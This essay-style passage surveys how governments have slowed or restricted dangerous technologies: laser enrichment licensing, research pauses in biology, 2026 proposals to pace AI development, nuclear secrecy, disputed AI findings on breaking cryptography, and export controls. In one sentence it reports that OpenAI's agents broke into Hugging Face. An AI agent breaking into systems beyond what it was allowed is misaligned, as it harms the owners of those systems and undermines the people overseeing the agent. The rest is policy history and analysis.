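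In November 2010 Francis Slakey of the American Physical Society (APS) asked the NRC to require a proliferation assessment from anyone applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The petition gave examples of questions that the existing process might miss:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert material?
- Could a country build and run such a plant undetected?
- Does it need unusual parts that governments could track?

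Slakey also wanted to know whether the technology offered a net public benefit, a question that Slakey and Cohen divide into technical, economic and legal issues. Nearly all of the 2,389 people and groups who commented on the petition supported it, though most sent the same email.

The NRC licensed the plant in September 2012 and rejected the petition the following June. It explained the rejection in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). The NRC argued that a company's assessment would be of little use because companies have no access to intelligence. The president, Congress and the State Department set nonproliferation policy, and the government had already assessed SILEX in 1999, before letting the technology into the country. The NRC also knew of no enrichment technology too small or efficient to detect. The plant in North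 Carolina would use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant and would be only a third to a half smaller. The NRC said that when it licenses a plant, it does not consider whether commercial success might tempt other countries to copy the method.

The first of these reasons is a good one, but it supports giving the task to a different body, not leaving it undone. According to Acton, the 1999 assessment covered only the transfer from Australia, not the effects of commercial success. He found that every part of the government had declined to assess those effects. Among organisations with detailed knowledge of SILEX, only the applicant had tried, in an unpublished paper that was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

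The comparison of plant sizes doesn't answer the petition either. Making 30 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 6,000 separative work units by the standard formula. A commercial plant might supply a thousand times as much, so officials can learn very little from its size about how small a secret plant could be.

APS (2013) called the decision unfortunate and said the rule would have immediately raised the barrier to proliferation. The commissioners' one concession was to tell their staff to review the rules periodically in case new enrichment or reprocessing technologies created new dangers (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

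An assessment might not have changed the outcome. If the United States had refused a licence, Silex Systems could have tried to take its technology elsewhere, and the British inquiry of 1977 showed how badly a careful judge can misread what other countries will do. Acton did not think the answer was obvious, but he points out that European governments must already show that the benefits of any new practice involving radiation outweigh the harm to health. They could apply the same test to proliferation.

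Low uranium prices then gave officials several more years. According to the NRC, GE Hitachi never built the plant, and its enrichment company, Global Laser Enrichment, gave up the licence in January 2021 as Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco took over the company. The new owners finished a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and applied to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government stores depleted uranium that still contains some uranium-235.

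The NRC licensed that plant on 30 November 2026. The review took 16 months, half as long as the NRC's past reviews of commercial enrichment plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The company may produce up to 6 million separative work units a year. Mercer (2026) calculates in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* that this maximum would equal 47 per cent of what American reactor operators bought in 2025.

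The owners have not made a final decision to invest the $1.76 billion the plant would cost. They aim to start production in 2030, two years after the last American waivers for Russian uranium expire, so the plant will not at first fill the gap those imports leave. CSIS still sees a need for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risk, much as the physicists did in 2010. Officials could carry one out before construction makes the project expensive to change.

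### Differential technology development

A government can also change the form a technology takes. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, some of it suitable for bombs. In 1978 the American government began paying scientists to develop low-enriched fuels and helping foreign operators switch to them. The Soviet Union had a similar programme.

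More than 100 research reactors and related plants have closed or converted from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, although many operators objected that they would get fewer neutrons for their experiments. Engineers still lack a suitable low-enriched fuel for some of the most powerful reactors. The United States also took back fuel it had supplied and helped Russia do the same. The programme worked well largely because operators could keep their reactors and most of their research.

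This is an example of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) divides the helpful technologies into three groups: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it, such as low-enriched fuel. The approach appeals to governments because they can pursue it alone, with grants and prizes, without forbidding anything.

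The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which work is protective. By the early 1970s American and Soviet leaders feared that missile defence, which looks purely defensive, would drive each side to build more missiles, and they limited it by treaty. Researchers who make AI models follow instructions more reliably also make them more useful, which attracts investment and can speed up the whole field. A virologist who learns which mutations help a virus spread may help vaccine makers or someone planning an attack. The idea therefore faces the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, because officials would have to predict a technology's effects while it is young.

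The objection is weaker than it sounds because officials only need to judge whether a research programme will speed up the defence more than the dangerous technology, not exactly when either will arrive. Suppose that the dangerous technology would otherwise arrive in ten years and the defence in twelve. If the programme brings the danger forward by six months and the defence by two years, the unprotected period shrinks from two years to six months.

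Some technologies are fairly easy to judge. Cleaner indoor air slows the spread of almost any airborne disease and barely helps an attacker. Low-enriched fuel makes a research reactor a much poorer source of bomb material. Laser enrichment is much harder to judge, because it could reduce dependence on Russian fuel but also make secret plants easier to build. Governments can fund clearly protective technologies generously and reserve formal assessments for the harder cases. But there may be too few clearly protective technologies to offset a fast-moving danger, in which case the remaining option is to slow the dangerous work.

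### Pauses in biology

The best-known research moratorium began in July 1974, when a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules requiring stronger containment for riskier experiments, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experiments revealed no special danger.

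The pause was short and covered only a few experiments, and the scientists had a clear task to finish before work could resume. Critics complained that it delayed useful research over a danger that turned out to be small, and that scientists had largely decided a public question among themselves. The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet weapons programme was beginning to apply the same techniques.

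Later American pauses have been harder to define. In 2011 two teams reported making a dangerous bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily halted such work for about a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible. Supporters of the halt feared that an accident could start a pandemic. Opponents said it held up work on vaccines and on spotting dangerous strains in nature. Officials lifted the halt in December 2017 and set up a special review process for risky proposals, but only a handful of projects went through it.

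President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" again in May 2025, until his administration could write a new policy. The administration missed his 120-day deadline for doing so.

Private and foreign laboratories can continue their work during a government funding pause. Officials also have to predict the results of experiments to decide which ones to stop, and they will miss dangerous work if they define it too narrowly or halt routine virology if they define it too broadly. A pause needs a clear task, as at Asilomar, or it can go on for a long time without anyone learning more about the risk.

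Mirror life is a rare case in which researchers called for restraint before the technology existed. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not attack it, and most predators could not digest it, so it might spread widely.

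The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders refuse to fund attempts to do so. It thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. Several international meetings followed, and in 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. As of late 2026 no laboratory has announced a mirror bacterium, but restraint still relies largely on promises by scientists and funders.

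The remaining dispute is about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make small ones without a mirror organism. Larger ones would be easier to produce with a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to build proteins, but building one would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism is still far out of reach and that fear of one shouldn't stop research on mirror-image molecules.

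Scientists could agree on the main point quite easily because almost nobody would lose anything by giving up mirror bacteria at this stage. No company sells them, and safer methods can provide most of the expected benefits.

### Proposals to slow or ban AI in 2026

Those who want to slow AI have a much harder task, because its developers already have customers, investors and rivals. Some calls to slow it nevertheless come from the developers themselves. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI company employees published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to support work with other countries on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated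 AI development".

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures on the statement and strongly endorsed its request, stressing that the aim was to prepare for later coordination. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It resembles the prepare-first strategy in the worked example above, but it does not commit the signatories' employers to anything, and preparation helps only if governments finish it in time.

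Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company that believes this could stop by itself, but it would expect its competitors to take its place.

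Amodei's position has moved in the same direction. Axios reported that in June he proposed mandatory tests for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and thought tougher rules might become necessary later. By September he was calling for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

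The waiting period is the most novel part of the plan. A company that produced two much stronger models a year would have to wait a total of 120 to 180 days, though it could continue other work. That is long enough to run many tests but probably too short to solve a serious problem that the tests reveal. A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, so the power to block training would matter more. The government would need its own experts to use that power well, and a way to confirm that developers were waiting.

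David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some basis, since a delay that applies to everyone may preserve the leading company's advantage. But the plan would also give officials power over Anthropic's own training, which a company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably not seek.

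Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. The signatories of a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The case for such a ban is that the first superintelligent system might do irreversible harm. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in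 use. A broad definition of the precursor traits would ban ordinary products, but with a narrow one, developers may realise only afterwards that they have built a banned system.

A ban in one country would also face the problem Ford and Carter had with reprocessing. Other countries ignored the American example when they expected to profit from the technology, and most governments expect to profit from AI. Supporters of a ban therefore need an agreement with China at least, while opponents can argue that without one, American restraint would only change which country develops the technology first.

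In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is closer to the Asilomar approach because it restricts only one kind of work. Legislators would still have to decide how much help from a model counts as recursive self-improvement, since developers already use AI to write and test the code for its successors.

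## Restricting what is published and shared

A government that allows dangerous work, or can't stop it, can still try to limit who learns the results. A few physicists tried this on their own with fission research more than a year before American institutions did.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. According to Ord, he transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he expected Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to see that it might allow a chain reaction. He decided to ask them to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had the idea independently within about a week of each other.

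Fermi at first thought a chain reaction unlikely, putting the chance at perhaps 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if people might die of it. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back publication of the measurements under way at Columbia University.

Joliot-Curie did not agree. Szilard wrote to him in early February, but on 18 March the Paris team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's group then cabled a more practical proposal: physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt secured their credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Joliot-Curie declined, partly because the American press had already reported some of the results. On 22 April his team published its count of the neutrons from each fission, and German officials reacted to the paper within a week. The Americans saw no point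 in keeping quiet alone and published that month too.

Fermi and Joliot-Curie both wanted credit for hard-won discoveries, so they were not neutral judges of the danger. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected on principle, because he believed science had to stay open and rise above national disputes.

Szilard had more success by the spring of 1940, when Europe was at war. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, and Louis Turner of Princeton not to publish the idea of making a bomb from what is now called plutonium. In June, however, a team at Berkeley published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and scientists working on fission protested. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit helped set up a review committee under the US National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it asked the authors to withhold the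 sensitive ones. Compliance was voluntary, but Smyth judged in his official account that the system worked very well. The system needed the consent of editors and authors in only one country, and most of them feared Germany by then.

### What the silence achieved

Graphite may have been the most valuable secret, because a correct figure from Fermi, a Nobel laureate, would have given the Germans a reason to check their own faulty measurement. But they overlooked a correct figure that Soviet physicists published, so they might have overlooked Fermi's too. Mark Walker, a historian of the German programme, has argued that German Army Ordnance knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because it looked cheaper. If Walker is right, Fermi's silence made little difference.

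Withholding the idea of a plutonium bomb achieved even less against Germany. American physicists worked it out in May 1940. By Ord's account, the Germans did so that July and the British early in 1941. The Soviet Union learned of it from spies only in 1943.

The halt in publication was itself a clue to the American bomb project. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery about fission that he had helped to make. He found none and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. Soviet intelligence already had British reports on the bomb by then, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed to the decision to restart Soviet work that year. Ord is unsure whether the Americans had any realistic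 way to avoid giving this clue.

### How spies defeated wartime secrecy

After the Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, it fenced in the sites, censored letters and told people only what they needed for their own jobs. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon (cited in Shapin, *Loose Talk*, 2021). Oppenheimer insisted on an exception at Los Alamos. He told General Groves that scientists had to talk across specialities to make progress, and he set up regular meetings where the heads of research divisions shared their problems.

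Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. In 1945 he gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, separately supplied information on the same design, which let Soviet scientists check one report against the other. They copied the design for their first bomb, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two.

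Even a small hint could save a lot of work. Soviet physicists calculated in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, but they had considered only designs with the uranium mixed evenly through the material that slows the neutrons. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. Ord writes that the Soviet physicists then looked again and almost immediately found the arrangement that works, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice.

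Groves worried more about careless talk than about Soviet spies. He knew that some of his scientists had communist connections but thought that strict political tests would exclude people he needed. He also kept the project secret from most of his own government. By Shapin's account, officials had formally told only seven members of Congress about it as the work neared success, and Truman learned of it only when he became president. Stalin probably already knew about the new weapon when Truman hinted at it to him at Potsdam in July 1945.

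Days after Hiroshima, the government published Smyth's account of the project. Groves had commissioned it to set out what scientists could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The first version mentioned by mistake that fission products can "poison" a reactor by absorbing its neutrons. Officials removed the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers later compared the two texts line by line, noticed the missing sentence and realised that poisoning was an important problem.

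### Secrecy by law

After the war, officials replaced these improvised arrangements with a permanent legal structure. Wellerstein's *Secrecy and the bomb* traces this change through the physicists who argued over it. Under ordinary classification, an official marks government information as secret, which binds the employees and contractors who receive it. An outsider who works out the same information independently can generally publish it.

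The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed that gap for nuclear technology. It created a category called "restricted data" for all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power. Lawyers later called this information "born secret" because it was secret from the moment someone thought of it, whether or not that person worked for the government. Anyone who shared it intending to harm the United States or help another country could face life imprisonment or death.

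The Atomic Energy Commission soon found the category hard to apply. Physicists with no link to the bomb project were writing popular articles about how a bomb might work. Censoring an article confirmed that it contained real secrets, and approving one seemed to confirm its contents. The Commission therefore adopted "no comment" as its standard answer.

A patent secrecy order is a narrower tool, since it does not cover anyone who publishes without applying for a patent. Under a 1951 American law, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency finds that disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts a year, officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 the patent office issued orders on two cryptographic inventions, one by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. It did so at the request of the National Security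 Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Both inventors protested publicly, and officials withdrew the orders within months.

The born-secret rule had its main test in 1979, when the *Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication. Warren reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to a nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly infringing the magazine's freedom of speech.

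The lawsuit showed every foreign government that Morland was broadly right. During the case, a researcher also found that officials had left reports containing similar secrets on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Madison newspaper printed an amateur researcher's letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the *Progressive* published the article. Because the case ended early, no higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally treat a private person's own ideas as born secret.

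### The dispute over altered bird flu

Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011 over the two ferret studies of the bird flu virus H5N1, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States. In December the American government's biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. Board members feared that someone could use the details to make a pandemic virus. Many virologists replied that health officials needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in nature, and that Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

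The compromise was to send the missing details only to people with a legitimate need for them. Officials could not make this work because nobody had agreed who would qualify or who would decide, and American law offered few ways to share an unclassified paper with some scientists and not others. In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board saw revised manuscripts in March and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his final paper to *Science*. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

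The board had become involved too late, after the experiments were over and many people had read the drafts. That March the American government began making this decision earlier for research it funded. Its new policy told funding agencies to look for dangerous experiments and agree with researchers on how to communicate the results. If that was not enough, an agency could ask for redactions, classify the work or end the grant. This lets officials intervene before there are dangerous results to leak but, like a funding pause, it doesn't cover laboratories that take no American money.

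### When secrecy buys time

The number of capable teams largely determines how long a secret lasts. Suppose that each team working on a problem has a 20 per cent chance of solving it in any year, independently of the others. With *n* rival teams, the average wait until one of them succeeds is:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8ⁿ) years

That gives 5 years for one rival, about 2 years for three and just over 1 year for ten. The 20 per cent figure is invented. Real teams also read the same journals and often get ideas at the same time, as physicists did in January 1939.

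Cryptography has two examples of discoveries kept secret. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a cipher for the American government discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes in a message alter the coded output. The NSA already knew of it, and both kept it secret. Academics published the method only in 1990, because hardly anyone outside government worked on ciphers in the 1970s. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, was rediscovered sooner. Clifford Cocks devised a practical version at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, in 1973, and the American academics behind RSA found the same method in 1977.

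| Secret | Who else could find it | Cost of using it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction in uranium, 1939 | Several teams, almost at once | Very high | Weeks |
| Plutonium as bomb material, 1940 | Several teams | Very high | 2 months against Germany, 3 years against the Soviet Union |
| Workable hydrogen bomb design, 1951 | A few weapons laboratories | High | 3 years against the Soviet Union, 16 against France |
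| Practical public-key cryptography, 1973 | A few academics | Low | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Almost nobody | Low | 16 years |

A secret also lasts longer if the idea is not obvious. Only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission became public, but three more thought of it in the week after. The hydrogen bomb took more insight. French physicists did not find a workable design until 1967, even though they knew one existed.

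A leak is more dangerous when the leaked information is easier to use. After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, the Soviets still had to build reactors and make plutonium, which took four more years. A biologist who learns the recipe for a dangerous virus may need only a laboratory and some skill. Governments are therefore most tempted to keep a technology secret when a single leak would do the most damage.

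### What secrecy costs

Secrecy prevents people from correcting mistakes, including those made by their own side. British physicists had made the same error about graphite as the Germans, and learned of it from the Americans. At Oak Ridge, the Army told the staff so little that they did not know how much enriched uranium they could safely store together, especially in water, where a smaller amount can start a chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the danger, and Feynman had to insist that the plant's managers learn some of the physics.

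Secrecy also makes honest behaviour look suspicious. The NSA had helped strengthen IBM's cipher against differential cryptanalysis but could not say so, and many outside cryptographers spent years suspecting that it had planted a hidden weakness. After the Second World War, nuclear secrecy divided the United States from Britain and made plans for international control harder to negotiate.

Secrecy also denies the public a chance to object. Officials held the 1949 debate on the hydrogen bomb almost entirely in secret, and Americans first heard of it because a senator let it slip on television. Classification then spread far beyond weapons. Shapin reports that 52.8 million new American documents in 2015 repeated information already classified elsewhere, and that the whole system cost nearly $17 billion in 2016.

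### The 2026 dispute over code-breaking research

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and the American government faced the same problem as Szilard. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that from the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

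The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Rumours spread in the second half of November, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, which still protects much of the internet. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic actually published four papers on 30 November about lattice cryptography, a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The attack would need an astronomical number of operations and a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

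Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed these results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. Publication carried little risk because there was no working attack to copy, and it let other experts check the mathematics.

The companies had other findings they did not publish. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, but would not name the algorithms, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

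The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, a summary of the report, Faisal (2026) writes that any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing them.

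In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no pause and defended the testing, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the system.

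The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who had argued a day earlier that research should continue. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries, with closer coordination with security agencies and time for defenders to respond. She opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies, and because people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument is a standard one in the field.

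Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her view that others will find them too, but this is weaker evidence about rivals without models as good as theirs. Her argument also only partly answers the fear of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work, and China could not steal results if no one had found them. But moving the research under the NSA would not remove that danger. The agency lost control of a method for breaking into Microsoft Windows that it had kept for years, and in 2017 attackers used it in WannaCry, a cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals. The NSA also has a reason to leave some weaknesses unrepaired, because it reads other countries' messages.

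The companies' policy of continuing the research while withholding the methods therefore seems better than a general pause, provided they can protect the results. The policy would be more convincing if independent cryptographers could examine the secret findings in confidence, as they did with the lattice papers. At present, outsiders have to trust the companies and governments when they say the threat is not immediate.

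Partial secrecy has already caused some confusion. The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say whether anyone had weakened them. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The warnings also showed rivals that there was something to find, much as the missing papers had shown Flerov. Officials could hardly avoid this, because they had to give some reason for asking people to replace their encryption urgently.

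VandeHei describes a wider "secret regulatory regime" in which the NSA examines unreleased AI models, and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei considers the approach smart and proactive. It may well be, but the public and most of Congress cannot judge whether officials are blocking the right models.

The weaknesses also have to stay secret until users have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, and American agencies have until 2035 to finish. Since open-weight models follow the best public ones so closely, other groups could well rediscover the weaknesses before the slower users have switched. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and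 switching to a new cipher will not protect messages that have already been recorded.

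## Restricting materials, equipment and finished systems

A government that can't keep an idea secret may still be able to control what people need to put it into practice. Such controls work best at a chokepoint, an essential input that few suppliers can provide.

Restricting an item takes five steps, and an evader can get through if any one of them is weak. Officials first describe the item precisely enough for a customs officer to recognise it, usually by something measurable such as the strength of a steel. They then find out who makes it and persuade other supplier countries to control it too, since a buyer refused in one country will try the next. Each exporter then has to apply for a licence. Before granting one, officials check who the buyer is and what the goods are for, and they may visit the buyer later to see whether the goods are still there. Finally, prosecutors pursue people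 who lie on the forms or ship without a licence.

### Buying up the world's uranium

During the Second World War, General Groves tried the simpler approach of buying the material before anyone else could. To find it, his staff reviewed tens of thousands of documents in a secret survey of more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by passing tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

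In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore and mining rights. Its most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Belgium agreed to a contract for ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, according to a diplomatic note published by the US State Department.

According to Ord, the two countries controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) gave his superiors rough estimates that became much worse the further ahead they went.

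| Type of supply | Share held by the Trust's countries |
|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing uranium | 97% |
| Large lower-grade deposits, ready for early commercial development | 60% |
| Large low-grade deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost were no object | 35% |

The Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest of the low-grade deposits. Groves admitted that complete control was impossible, but he thought the Soviet Union could use its poor ore only if it disregarded the cost entirely. Officials who discussed his report added that using this ore would take a revolution in extraction methods, according to minutes also published by the US State Department.

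Stalin disregarded the cost. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, writes that the secret police took over the uranium mines in 1944 and worked them with prisoners. They still had only 430 tons of ore in the spring of 1945, and the shortage held up the bomb programme for the first few years after the war. Much richer supplies then came from Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. The head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

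The Trust probably delayed the Soviet bomb, and it secured ore for the American one. But Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy in the British embassy, seems to have told Moscow about the purchases, so Stalin learned that his wartime allies were working against him. Groves had treated a high price as a barrier, as it would be for a company, but a government that thinks its survival is at stake will pay far more than the market price.

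### The suppliers' lists

Under Article III.2 of the NPT, a party may supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and surveillance that the IAEA uses to detect diversion to weapons.

The treaty does not list the equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). They drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

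India's 1974 nuclear test drew attention to two gaps in export controls. The Zangger Committee's list covered equipment but not technology, such as blueprints and training, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*). In 1975, seven suppliers, including France, began meeting in London (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The group adopted the Zangger list and added its own conditions (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *Why was the NSG created?*).

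In 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had equipped its enrichment programme partly with ordinary industrial goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a second export control list, covering dual-use items such as precision machine tools. Its guidelines now also include catch-all controls, according to a presentation by the group (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). These require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or has been warned by officials, that the buyer may use the item for a weapon.

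Forty-eight governments take part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but participation is voluntary (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2023), and the group cannot punish a member that breaks the guidelines. In 2008 the members exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. Supporters argued that the exemption brought India closer to the common rules. Critics replied that India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, was getting special treatment because it was a large market and a useful partner for the United States.

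### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan used his contacts in Europe and centrifuge plans he had taken from Urenco to build an enrichment plant in Pakistan, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. His buyers looked for goods that officials had not thought to put on export control lists. In the late 1970s they bought inverters, which regulate the speed of a centrifuge's motor, from a factory in England. Textile mills use inverters too, and Britain restricted them only after a member of parliament asked about the order.

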